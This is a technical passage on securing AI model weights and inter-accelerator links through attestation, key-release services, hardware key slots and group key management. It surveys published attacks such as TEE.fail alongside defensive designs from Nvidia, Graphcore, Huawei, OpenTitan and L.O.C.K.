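The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardizes these checks, so a server can check chips from different makers in the same way. The industry group DMTF publishes it, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard. One side, the requester, sends each message and the other side, the responder, answers it. With an H100, the requester is Nvidia's driver inside a confidential virtual machine, and the responder is a processor in the GPU. A full exchange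 goes as follows:

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which version, features and ciphers the two sides will use.
2. GET_DIGESTS requests hashes of the chip's certificate chains. A requester that already has a matching chain can skip the next message.
3. GET_CERTIFICATE fetches the chain.
4. CHALLENGE sends a new random number, which the chip signs. An old recording won't work, because it contains a different number.
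5. GET_MEASUREMENTS fetches the firmware measurements, which the chip can also sign.
6. KEY_EXCHANGE carries the requester's half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The chip replies with its own half and a signature that covers both.
7. FINISH carries a code that the requester computes from the new shared secret and the messages so far. If the code is right, both sides have the same secret and nobody has altered the conversation.

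The two sides derive their session keys from the shared secret. Steps 4 and 5 are optional in the standard, and makers can vary the order. The H100's driver agrees on the secret while the GPU starts up, and the verifier requests the attestation report afterward. The requester can also prove its identity during the key exchange. Two accelerators would both need to prove their identities before trusting each other. Version 1.4 of the standard, from 2025, also covers the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

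The exchange is fairly quick. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) measured a start-up time of tens of milliseconds on a virtual device. At 50 milliseconds each, a single verifier would need an hour to check 72,000 chips one by one. If every server checks its own four chips at the same time as the others, the whole site would take a fifth of a second, although real chips and the queries to Nvidia would add to that.

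Some devices on the path don't support all seven steps. Nvidia (2025) lists eight SPDM commands for its network devices. These commands let a device present certificates and signed measurements, but they don't include KEY_EXCHANGE. An operator can therefore use SPDM to check such a device, but needs another protocol to agree on a key with it.

### Tying the report to the key

A verifier can check a genuine chip and still send the key to an impostor. Suppose it sends its random number to machine M, which has no protection. M forwards the number to a genuine H100 elsewhere, gets back a signed report and sends it to the verifier. The report passes the check because every signature is valid and the random number is correct. If the verifier then agrees on a key with M in a separate exchange, M gets the key even though the verifier checked only the H100.

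To prevent this, the H100 has to sign its half of the key exchange, *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, together with the verifier's half. M can still forward the messages, but it doesn't have *b* and so can't compute the shared secret *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. If M substitutes its own value, the signature no longer matches. A design that uses one-way delivery instead of a key exchange can put the chip's temporary public key in the signed report.

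Designers get this wrong in practice. Sardar (2026) analyzed ways of adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and found relay attacks like M's. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Attesting during the TLS handshake requires invasive changes to the protocol, while attesting before or after it leaves the designer to tie the attestation to the connection.

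The same problem arises inside a server, because the processor and the GPU each produce a report. Intel and Nvidia offer a combined service that checks both reports for Intel's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's H100s. The customer still needs to know that the reports come from the same machine, since two valid reports from different machines would look much the same as two from one machine.

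### The decision to release a key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for delivering the key to a model's weights. A key management service (KMS), which may keep its keys in an HSM, holds the wrapping key. The program that will run the model starts in a protected environment and makes a temporary key pair. Delivery then takes four steps:

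1. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the untrusted host.
2. It sends an attestation that includes its temporary public key, along with the wrapped weight-file key.
3. The KMS checks the attestation's signature and compares its contents with a policy.
4. If they match, the KMS unwraps the weight-file key, encrypts it under the temporary public key and sends it back.

The host carries every message but can't read the key, because the temporary private key never leaves the protected environment.

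The same steps would work for a rack's link secret. A sensible policy might require a certificate chain that ends at Nvidia's root, an identity on the operator's own list, an approved firmware version, debugging switched off, and a random number that the KMS issued within the past minute. If one of the rack's 72 chips fails a check, it doesn't get the secret and can't exchange data with the others.

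If an operator updates the firmware before adding its measurements to the policy, no chip can get a key after the next restart. Forgetting to remove the old measurements is more dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version of the program with a known flaw, let it obtain the key legitimately, and then exploit the flaw. They also point out that an intruder who can edit the policy doesn't need to forge anything. For example, someone with a stolen AWS administrator account could find the encrypted weights, add their own name to the policy and ask the KMS to decrypt them.

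The whitepaper therefore compares three places for the KMS. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider or anyone who takes over the customer's account could use it to decrypt the model. Running the KMS on a separate machine removes that risk, but the model's owner must then build a secure service and validate attestations correctly. In the third option, the KMS runs inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's level 4 as effectively requiring this option, which is awkward to build because some of these environments lose all their data when they stop.

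For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when the weights need decrypting. They also want every party to be able to audit the program's source code and rebuild it into an identical binary, because a measurement alone identifies a program without showing whether it can be trusted.

Which chip holds the key depends on the accelerator. In one version of the design, the accelerator sends its own attestation to the KMS and only it can unwrap the key, so the host's processor passes along data it can't read. In the other version, which suits the H100, a protected environment on the host's processor gets the key, decrypts the weights, and encrypts them again for the GPU. The processor therefore needs as much protection as the GPU. The whitepaper doesn't cover the links between accelerators, including NVLink and InfiniBand, so neither version protects the weights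 as they move from one accelerator to another.

### Azure, Google Cloud and AWS

The three largest cloud providers offer their own versions of this procedure. They differ mainly in what leaves the key service.

Microsoft's version, secure key release, can release the HSM's key itself. The customer marks the key as exportable and attaches a policy to it. A confidential virtual machine sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service and receives a signed token, which includes a public key. If the token satisfies the policy, the HSM encrypts the key under that public key and releases it. The virtual machine then has a lasting copy, and the HSM can't count or stop the uses of that copy. The customer can make the release policy permanent, which blocks the policy-editing attack but prevents later corrections.

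In Google's Confidential Space, an attestation service checks the virtual machine and the program in it, then issues a token. The program uses the token to get permission to call Google's KMS, which unwraps the weight-file key and returns it over an encrypted connection. The wrapping key stays in the KMS. Anyone who holds the token can use it, so the program must keep it inside the virtual machine.

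AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that a customer splits off from an ordinary one. The enclave attaches its attestation to its request to AWS's KMS, which compares the measurements with the key's policy. KMS encrypts its reply under the public key in the attestation, as in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. An enclave has processors and memory but no accelerator, so it is not enough on its own for a large model.

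| System | Who checks the evidence | Where the wrapping key stays | Who ends up with the weight-file key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure secure key release | Microsoft's attestation service and HSM | HSM, with a copy in the virtual machine if the customer releases it | Confidential virtual machine |
| Google Confidential Space | Google's attestation service | Google's KMS | Confidential virtual machine |
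| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | AWS's KMS | AWS's HSMs | Enclave |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, KMS inside the enclave | The model owner's KMS | Protected environment | Protected environment |

In all three cloud versions, the provider runs the service that applies the policy. That may be enough for a customer worried about outside hackers, but one who distrusts the provider gains less, because the same company supplies the machine, checks the evidence and guards the key.

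### Forged statements with real signatures

All of this assumes that only genuine protected environments can sign attestations. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that broke this assumption for most current server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The researchers built it for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment and simple soldering tools, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

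Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Researchers watched this traffic while an Intel processor signed something and recovered one of the keys that Intel's processors use to certify their attestations. The machine was up to date and had Intel's fully trusted status. They also extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

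With the Intel key, the researchers could sign a report with any contents they liked, on any computer. The report would have a valid signature, an unrevoked certificate chain ending at Intel's root, and the measurements the KMS's policy required. The KMS would then encrypt the model's key under the attacker's public key, taken from the report. Tying the report to the key exchange doesn't help, because the attacker chooses both.

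The team didn't need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. A GPU's own secrets are harder to extract because its memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the silicon.

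TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on older DDR4 servers. According to Intel, WireTap also relied on passively observing repeated ciphertext, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses to read and write protected data. Attackers don't always need a probe. Intel and Microsoft reviewed the security of Intel's confidential virtual machines and found three flaws that let an attacker forge attestation data or take over the software that enforces the protection. Companies can patch such flaws, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

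### What the manufacturers answered

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix for the TEE.fail attack, saying that the product is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia learned of the attack in June 2025 and acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

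The manufacturers had excluded such physical attacks beforehand, but their customers had often ignored the exclusion. Several blockchain services let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. For an AI company, the exclusion means these products don't meet RAND's first condition for level 4, which is that the protected environment must resist physical attack.

Intel revoked the certificate behind a demonstration bot that the researchers had set up to produce fake attestations. In November 2025, Intel told customers to refresh their revocation lists, because a verifier with an older stored copy would still accept the bot's output. Revocation works only if someone notices the theft, and a spy who stole a key would be unlikely to reveal it.

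### Lists of known chips and proof of location

The cheapest way for an attacker to get a usable key is to buy a server, take it home and spend as long as necessary extracting its key. If a KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, that key is enough to pass its check, and the attacker never has to enter the data center.

A register of known chips stops this. The operator records the identity of every processor and accelerator when it is installed, and the KMS rejects any other chip, even one with a valid certificate. For the hypothetical site, one 32-byte entry for each of 18,000 servers and 72,000 accelerators takes up less than 3 megabytes. The register should also record which accelerators belong to which server, so that nobody can present an attestation from a GPU in another machine. The register must be as hard to alter as the key policy, and staff must update it whenever they replace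 a part.

A company that rents its machines may not know which chips it will get. Engineers at Intel are drafting a format for the owner or cloud provider to sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The verifier matches this statement against the identity in the attestation. The format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period. If a provider sells an old server, the buyer could exploit a statement that is still valid. The draft recommends resetting the processor's identity whenever the processor changes hands, which makes the old statement useless.

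*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes checking a machine's location. The verifier requests a second signed report from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, then confirms that both reports describe the same machine. *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from the data center's operator. The scheme assumes that the provider guards its buildings, issues honest certificates and received the server uncompromised. It is a reasonable defense against an outsider with a stolen key, but offers little protection to a customer who fears the provider or a government with power over it.

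A register or a location check also doesn't stop someone who probes an approved server where it stands. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, and argues that only guards, cameras and access controls now protect a data center's attestation keys. Processors with better memory encryption would help, but Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to make that encryption work for the terabyte of memory in a modern server. In the meantime, an operator can reduce the damage by delivering link keys directly to the accelerators, so that a stolen processor key isn't enough to obtain them.

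## Getting a key into a chip without software handling it

Because no private cable connects the HSM to each accelerator, a link key has to travel over the data center's network to the host, whose driver passes it across PCIe to the accelerator. Software on the host can copy whatever it forwards, so the key must stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator.

In the basic mechanism, the HSM encrypts the key with a public key whose matching private key exists only in the chip. Ordinary software carries the ciphertext to the chip, where a security processor or a fixed circuit decrypts it. The decrypted key travels over private wires into a key slot, a hardware register that an encryption circuit can use but software can't read. Programs then refer to the key by its slot number, much as programs that call an HSM refer to a key by its handle.

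### One key from end to end

In this small example, the arithmetic is modulo 23 and the public base is 5. The accelerator has picked the secret number 6 and published 5<sup>6</sup>, which is 8. The HSM has checked an attestation that includes the 8 and now has to deliver the link key 27.

1. The HSM picks a temporary secret, 13, and computes 5<sup>13</sup>, which is 21.
2. It raises the chip's public number to its own secret. 8<sup>13</sup> is 18, which becomes the shared secret.
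3. It XORs the link key 27 with 18 to get 9, and sends out 21 and 9.
4. The host's driver copies 21 and 9 to the accelerator.
5. A circuit in the accelerator computes 21<sup>6</sup>, which is also 18, and XORs it with 9 to recover 27.
6. Wires carry 27 to slot 3 of the link's encryption circuit, and the driver gets back only a message that slot 3 is full.

| Component | What it handles |
|---|---|
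| HSM | 13, 18 and the link key 27 |
| Network, host and driver | 8, 21 and 9 |
| Unwrapping circuit | 6, 18 and the link key 27 |
| Link's encryption circuit | The link key 27, and the data before and after encryption |
| Program on the accelerator | The slot number and the unencrypted data |

A real system uses far larger numbers, and replaces the XOR with a method such as AES key wrap that detects tampering.

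The example is still insecure because anyone can use the public number 8 to encrypt a key to this chip. A malicious host could pick its own link key, wrap it correctly and have the chip load it into slot 3. The chip would then encrypt the weights under a key the host knows. To prevent this, the HSM has to sign each delivery, or the temporary public key used for it, and the chip has to check the signature before it fills the slot. The chip's attestation should also cover the public key the chip uses for that check, or the host could substitute another.

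### Three versions of the claim

"Software never handles the key" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers never have the key, but firmware on the accelerator does. This protects the key from an intruder with administrator rights on the server.

A stronger version also keeps the key away from the accelerator's main firmware, which schedules work, manages memory and responds to the driver. That code is large and continually takes commands from the host, so it probably has exploitable bugs. Only the security processor's much smaller firmware handles the key.

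In the strongest version, fixed circuits do all the unwrapping and loading, so no programmable processor ever holds the key and a firmware bug can't leak it. But nobody can patch a fixed circuit. If quantum computers break Diffie–Hellman, a chip that does the key agreement in fixed logic will need replacing, while one that does it in firmware can switch to ML-KEM with an update.

### The pay-television key ladder

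Pay-television companies had to solve this problem for receivers in the attacker's home. The broadcaster encrypts a channel with a key, called a control word, that typically changes every 5 to 10 seconds. Client software in the decoder works out each control word and passes it to a decryption chip. *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (Roelse, 2013) explains that an attacker can generally read or change messages between the software and the chip with little trouble. Pirates captured control words on this path and sent them to other people's decoders in real time.

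Decoder makers protect the path with a key ladder, in which each key decrypts the next and only the last one reaches the decryption circuit. Roelse, who worked for the security firm Irdeto, proposed this version:

1. The chip checks the sender's signature on a message, then uses its private key to decrypt a long-term key from it.
2. The long-term key decrypts a random number.
3. The chip hashes the random number together with the sender's public key. The result is the control word.

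Because of the hash, someone who has captured only a control word can't feed it to another chip without finding a random number that hashes to it.

The ladder has several steps because broadcasting is one-way and bandwidth is scarce. With ten million decoders, sending each one a separate 16-byte message every ten seconds would take 128 megabits per second, more than a typical satellite transponder carries. The broadcaster therefore sends each chip its long-term key only occasionally, and sends the random number to all authorized decoders at once, encrypted under a key they share. A data center has far fewer chips and a two-way network, so an HSM can address each chip separately.

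Roelse's ladder doesn't hide the control word from the decoder's client software. The client receives the random number, encrypts it for the chip, and could compute the hash itself. The broadcaster relies on being able to update a compromised client remotely.

The design's main advantage is easier recovery from a break-in. In earlier key ladders, a central party kept a secret that matched something built into the chips, so a thief who stole that secret could force the broadcaster to replace every decoder. In Roelse's design, each chip has its own private key and the central party stores only public keys. After a break-in, the broadcaster can issue new certificates and long-term keys to the same chips. Similarly, if an accelerator manufacturer keeps copies of the private keys it puts in its chips, one theft from the manufacturer exposes every customer's deliveries.

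### OpenTitan and the Secure Enclave

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Google launched with partners in 2019, keeps some keys where no program can read them. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip's key manager puts keys meant for software in registers that programs can read, and keys meant for hardware in registers wired directly to one circuit, such as the AES cipher. OpenTitan calls the second method sideloading. The *Programmer's Guide* adds that software chooses where each key goes but never has access to the internal key from which the manager derives them.

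A program could try to get around this by requesting the same key twice, once for the AES circuit and once for itself. It would receive two different keys, because the manager mixes a different fixed value into the derivation for each destination. Key diversification defends HSMs against malicious sequences of commands in much the same way. In the newer version of OpenTitan's key manager, each slot also has a policy that determines whether its secret may produce usable keys. The manager stores a secret as two random-looking values whose XOR is the secret, which makes it harder to infer from the chip's power consumption.

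The newer version weakens the guarantee a little if a designer has a programmable coprocessor derive the key. The newer *Programmer's Guide* then relies on that coprocessor's hardware to protect the key.

For an AI cluster, the bigger limitation is that OpenTitan derives these keys from a secret inside the chip. Two accelerators with different secrets would derive different keys and couldn't decrypt each other's messages. An operator could send each chip a shared key, encrypted under that chip's sideloaded key, but an AES circuit normally returns its output to the program that called it, so that program would receive the shared key.

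Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones and recent Macs, uses an extra layer of wrapping to keep file keys from the main processor's software. According to Apple's platform security guide, the Enclave creates a temporary wrapping key at start-up and sends it over dedicated wires to an AES circuit between the flash storage and main memory. When an app opens a file, the Enclave unwraps the file's key and wraps it again under the temporary one. The main processor's file-system driver passes the wrapped key to the AES circuit, which unwraps it internally. The driver never handles the unwrapped key, but the Enclave's own firmware does. Keys derived from the identifier fused into the chip are better protected, because even the Enclave's firmware can only request operations that use them.

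### L.O.C.K. for storage drives

The closest published match to the whole mechanism is L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), a specification for storage drives. Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data center hardware, published it. Cloud providers usually destroy old drives because they don't trust the drives' firmware to erase the encryption keys properly. L.O.C.K. removes key handling from that firmware, with the aim of making erasure reliable enough for drives to be reused (OCP, 2025).

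A remote service checks the drive's certificates, then encrypts an access key with the drive's public key and sends it through the host. A security block based on Caliptra, an open-source design, decrypts the access key and combines it with secrets held in the drive. The combination unlocks the media key, which encrypts the stored data. The media key goes into a slot in the block's key vault, and a circuit copies it from there to a write-only register in the drive's encryption engine. Neither the host nor the drive's firmware ever has the media key.

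Keeping the media key from the security block's own firmware was harder. AES-GCM encrypts by XOR, so encrypting a ciphertext with the same key and nonce decrypts it. Compromised firmware could send an encrypted media key to the AES circuit to be encrypted again, and the circuit would return the plaintext key as if it were ciphertext, without the firmware ever reading the wrapping key.

OCP solves this by encrypting the media key twice. The inner layer uses a simpler mode, AES-ECB, in which encryption and decryption are different operations. Whenever the circuit decrypts with the inner key, the hardware sends the result to the vault, never to firmware. The block derives the inner key at start-up from secrets that later firmware can't reach, so compromised firmware can't create a second copy of it in a slot with looser rules.

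OCP also lists the secrets that this firmware can still read, including the private keys that decrypt access keys, the access keys themselves, and each new random media key when it is created. Most of these gaps come from missing connections in the hardware. For example, Caliptra has no path from its random number generator to its AES circuit, so firmware has to copy the new key from one to the other. The security block's firmware could also read a link key if an operator delivered it the way L.O.C.K. delivers an access key.

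OCP published version 1.0 of L.O.C.K. before anyone had written the firmware for the block, and Microsoft describes it as implemented in Caliptra 2.1. L.O.C.K. protects only stored data. Its interface to the encryption engine has three commands, which load a key, unload a key or erase all keys. An engine on a network link would need much the same commands.

### Graphcore's ITX

The British company Graphcore put key slots into an AI accelerator in 2020. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe ITX, a set of experimental additions to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The host's processor needs no protection of its own, because it never handles anything but ciphertext. A training job runs as follows:

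1. The model's developer compiles the job on a trusted computer and encrypts the program and starting weights. Each data provider encrypts its own data. They upload everything to the untrusted server.
2. A security chip on the accelerator's board puts the IPU into a trusted mode, which cuts off the host's access to its memory and settings, and issues an attestation.
3. Each party checks the attestation, agrees on a secret with the security chip, and sends its keys encrypted under that secret.
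4. The security chip's firmware unwraps the keys and loads them into AES circuits between the IPU's PCIe interface and its cores.
5. The cores fetch the program and data in blocks of up to 1 kilobyte, which the AES circuits decrypt and check on the way in.
6. The finished model leaves encrypted under a key that only its intended recipients can get.

A full 1,024-byte block contains 992 bytes of data, a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, so encryption takes up about 3 percent of the PCIe traffic. The AES circuits keep up with the PCIe link, and the additions together occupy less than 1 percent of the chip. Each circuit has 16 key slots. If a job needs more keys, the untrusted host tells the security chip when to swap them. Wrong instructions from the host can make decryption fail, but they don't let it obtain any data.

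Vaswani and colleagues trained three small image-recognition networks with and without ITX. With ITX, the largest took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, which is 3 percent longer. The smallest took 58 percent longer, because the fixed time needed to start and end the protected session was large compared with such a short job. Encryption during the run accounted for 4 percent of the added time. If that share also holds for the largest network, encryption added less than two seconds to its run.

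These results are encouraging for PCIe, but the test used only one IPU at reduced speed, and the largest network had only about 1.7 million weights. The links between IPUs weren't encrypted. The security chip is separate from the IPU, so its keys cross the circuit board, where a technician with a probe might read them. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the security chip's functions onto the IPU and adding AES circuits to the links between IPUs.

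The security chip generates its own root secret when it first starts, and the manufacturer never has a copy. So someone who stole Graphcore's records couldn't use them to impersonate chips already in service.

### ASCEND-CC on Huawei's accelerator

ITX needed new circuits, but *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result on an existing accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A, by changing its firmware and supporting software. The model's owner and the user each set up a key with the accelerator and send it only encrypted data. The firmware blocks the host from accessing the relevant memory while that memory holds plaintext, as the SL5 draft later required.

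The decryption runs as ordinary code on four Arm processor cores inside the accelerator. The host never has the keys, but the accelerator's firmware does, so this is the weakest form of keeping keys away from software. A flaw in that firmware could expose the keys along with the model.

In tests with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, ASCEND-CC added 0.91 percent to the inference time of GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights, and 0.028 percent to that of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. With 50 tokens, GPT-Neo's overhead rose to 16 percent because the fixed delays were spread over less computation. Preparing GPT-Neo for use also took 50 to 71 percent longer, but this happens only once per session.

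The overhead is small mainly because the weights need decrypting only once and a prompt of 2,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes. The four cores reached at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and about 1.6 with larger blocks. Even the higher rate is less than 1 percent of what a Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink. Firmware can protect what enters and leaves an accelerator, but the links between accelerators need dedicated circuits.

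### Nvidia's drivers hold the keys

Nvidia took a different approach and made software on the host's processor part of the protected system. On the H100, a driver in the confidential virtual machine holds the session keys from the SPDM exchange. Gu and colleagues found that other software in the virtual machine, including the driver for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, gets some of its keys from this driver. The GPU has its own AES hardware, but at the host end of the PCIe link, the keys are in the virtual machine's memory.

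*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation checks pass. Attestation controls when the keys become available, but software in the virtual machine can still hold them.

An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine, or defeats its memory encryption, can therefore copy the keys. This matters more for weights than for data that the virtual machine itself prepares, which the same attacker could read directly. ITX keeps weights encrypted all the way to the accelerator, whereas the H100's virtual machine has to decrypt them.

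| Design | Where the key comes from | Software that can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Roelse's pay-TV ladder | Broadcaster | The decoder's client software |
| OpenTitan, hardware keys | Derived inside the chip | None |
| Apple's Secure Enclave, file keys | Created inside the device | The Enclave's firmware |
| L.O.C.K., media keys | Created or derived inside the drive | The security block's firmware, when it creates a random key |
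| Graphcore ITX | The model's owner and data providers | The security chip's firmware |
| ASCEND-CC | Agreed with the accelerator | The accelerator's firmware |
| Nvidia H100 | Agreed with the GPU | Drivers in the virtual machine, and GPU firmware |

None of these designs both accepts a key from outside and keeps it from every programmable processor. A chip that did both, as the forum scheme proposed, would need OpenTitan's private wiring, L.O.C.K.'s rule that decrypted keys go only to the vault, and a circuit that also does the public-key step. Each part looks feasible, but combining them at the speed of a scale-up link would be new.

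### Using a key without reading it

Some code has to be able to use a key slot, and an attacker who controls that code may not need the key itself. If the driver can have a circuit decrypt messages with the key in slot 3 and return the result, an attacker who controls the driver can submit recorded traffic and read the decrypted messages. The forum proposal expects early versions to make this mistake.

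Better hardware could restrict each key slot to decrypting only data that arrives from one particular link, writing the result only to protected memory, and rejecting any counter value it has already accepted. An intruder who controls the driver then couldn't use the slot to decrypt recorded traffic.

But the plaintext must still exist inside the accelerator, because the chip can't multiply encrypted weights at any useful speed. Code on the chip can send out this plaintext without handling a key. In ITX, each packet that leaves a core contains a bit that controls whether it is encrypted, and the core's program sets that bit. A malicious program could clear the bit and send the weights to the host in plaintext. ITX therefore depends on running the right program. In its design, the IPU decrypts the program, hashes it and compares the hash with the expected one, although the prototype didn't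 yet do this.

ASCEND-CC has to prevent a similar trick. The host decides where in the accelerator's memory the inputs and outputs go, so it could give the model's own address as the output location and collect the weights as if they were an answer. The firmware records what each memory region contains and releases only encrypted output. It also checks that the host hasn't added, removed or reordered any of the model's operations.

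Pay-TV pirates didn't need to break the cipher. Control words, the keys that decrypted the broadcast, expired within seconds, but frequent key changes do little against someone who still controls a working receiver.

### What a key slot still gains

An attacker who can use a key but not copy it has to work through that chip while the access lasts, and has to get the decrypted data out. If the attacker can copy the key, only 32 bytes need to leave the site. Under RAND's suggested cap on outgoing data, sending out the hypothetical one-terabyte model would take 20 years, while sending out a key would take a fiftieth of a second. An attacker who already had a copy of the encrypted weights could then use the key to read the whole model on a computer anywhere.

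An operator can also withdraw a key if nobody has copied it. OpenTitan overwrites a cleared slot with random values, ITX erases its key registers whenever the chip leaves trusted mode, and a L.O.C.K. drive can destroy one of its root secrets by blowing every fuse that stores it. With Azure's secure key release, the operator cannot withdraw a key once a virtual machine has it.

Withdrawing a key depends on the component that gives the order. In L.O.C.K., the drive's firmware must clear the encryption engine when it destroys one of the keys, and compromised firmware might not do so. A circuit that erases its own key slot after a fixed time or amount of traffic would be safer, because the chip would lose access unless the HSM renewed it. On a link, the operator can also shut out a suspect accelerator without its cooperation by giving all the other chips a new key, since the old key can't decrypt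 anything they send after that.

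## Sharing keys among thousands of chips

An operator loading keys into chips' key slots has to decide which chips share a key. If every pair of chips has its own key, a thief who copies one can read only what those two chips send each other, but the number of keys grows roughly with the square of the number of chips. If the whole cluster shares one key, each chip needs only one slot, but a single theft exposes all the traffic.

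### Counting the keys

If every pair of chips has its own key, *n* chips need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. That is 28 keys for a server with 8 chips, 2,556 for a rack of 72, and about 5 billion for a cluster of 100,000.

Pairwise keys are practical for small groups. Gu and colleagues say that protecting transfers among several H100s requires a key for each pair, because a GPU can't directly access another GPU's protected memory and the connection between them is considered untrusted. With 100,000 chips, each would need 99,999 keys. They take up only 3.2 megabytes per chip, but an encryption circuit has far fewer key slots (Graphcore's had 16). An HSM that wraps 10,000 keys per second would also take nearly 12 days to deliver every chip's keys.

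Most pairs of chips in a large cluster never communicate, so they don't need a shared key. If a chip exchanges data with the 71 others in its rack and 100 elsewhere, it needs 171 pairwise keys. But pairwise keys are inefficient when a chip sends the same data to many others, because it has to encrypt the data again for each one.

A compromise is to give each sender one key, which it shares with every permitted receiver. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this scheme because AI chips often send the same data to many receivers, and the sender then needs to encrypt it only once. However, a compromised receiver can also read what the sender transmits to other chips, if it can tap the link.

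A chip that shares the sender's key can impersonate the sender, since anyone who can check an AES-GCM tag can also make one. *Technical Options* suggests that each chip occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its recent messages. The next signature would then expose a forgery, although the receiver might already have used the false data.

### Computing keys instead of storing them

Chips don't have to store all these keys if they can compute them when needed. Suppose every chip in a rack has the same master secret. To send data, chip 17 puts the master secret and its number through a one-way function and uses the result as its key. The receiver finds the number 17 in the packet and computes the same key. PSP and Ultra Ethernet, two designs for protecting data center networks, use derived keys.

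An attacker who steals only chip 17's key can't compute the master secret or chip 18's key. But the master secret is enough to compute every key in the rack, so it needs a key slot that allows only derivation and sends the derived keys straight to the encryption circuit.

Each receiver can instead have its own secret and derive from it a different key for every sender. It gives the sender that key when they first connect, then discards it, since it can recompute the key whenever a packet arrives. The sender must still store one key per destination, but extracting one chip's secret and stored keys exposes only that chip's traffic.

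The table assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips in which any chip may send data to any other.

| Scheme | Stored in each chip | One stolen key exposes | All the keys in one chip expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per pair | 99,999 keys | One pair's traffic | That chip's traffic |
| One key per sender | 100,000 keys | One sender's traffic | All traffic |
| Derived from a shared master secret | 1 secret | One sender's traffic, or all traffic if it is the master secret | All traffic |
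| Derived from each receiver's own secret | 1 secret and 99,999 sending keys | One sender's traffic to one receiver, or everything sent to that receiver if it is the secret | That chip's traffic |
| One key for the group | 1 key | All traffic | All traffic |

Sharing a master secret among fewer chips limits the damage if someone steals it. If each rack has its own secret, as in the key hierarchy described earlier, stealing it from one chip exposes the 72 chips in that rack instead of all 100,000. Traffic between racks then needs separate keys.

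### Separate nonces for each sender

If 72 chips share an AES-GCM key and each starts its nonce counter at 1, their first messages all use the same nonce, which exposes those messages to the XOR attack described earlier.

McGrew and Weis (2010), in *Using Counter Modes with Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) and Authentication Header (AH)*, solve this for IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet packets. Each packet carries an 8-byte number that forms part of the nonce. The key server gives every sender a different ID, which fills the first bits of that number, and the sender's own counter fills the rest. With an 8-bit ID, the first sender uses the hexadecimal numbers from 0100000000000001 to 01FFFFFFFFFFFFFF, and the second starts at 0200000000000001, so their ranges never overlap.

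A longer ID allows more senders but fewer packets from each. An 8-bit ID leaves 2<sup>56</sup> packets per sender, enough for more than two years at a billion packets per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 17-bit IDs, which leave 2<sup>47</sup> packets, or 39 hours at the same rate. The standard only requires equipment to support IDs of 8, 12 and 16 bits, and even 16 bits are too few for the hypothetical site's 72,000 chips.

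*Group Key Management Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov and Weis, 2025) requires a separate ID for every encryption module that sends data. A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink links. If each link had its own encryption circuit, a rack of 72 GPUs would need 1,296 IDs, more than the 256 that 8 bits can represent.

The key server also issues a new ID whenever a sender registers again, because it has no record of which nonces the sender has already used. If the hypothetical site had 17-bit IDs and restarted all its chips under the same key, it would need 144,000 IDs but have only 131,072, so it should issue a new key at every full restart.

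This scheme depends on every chip using its own ID. A faulty chip that used another chip's ID could expose the traffic of both to an eavesdropper who doesn't have the key. Sharing a key also makes it harder to detect old packets that are sent again. Smyslov and Weis say that IPsec receivers can't filter these out when many senders share a key, because each sender numbers its packets separately.

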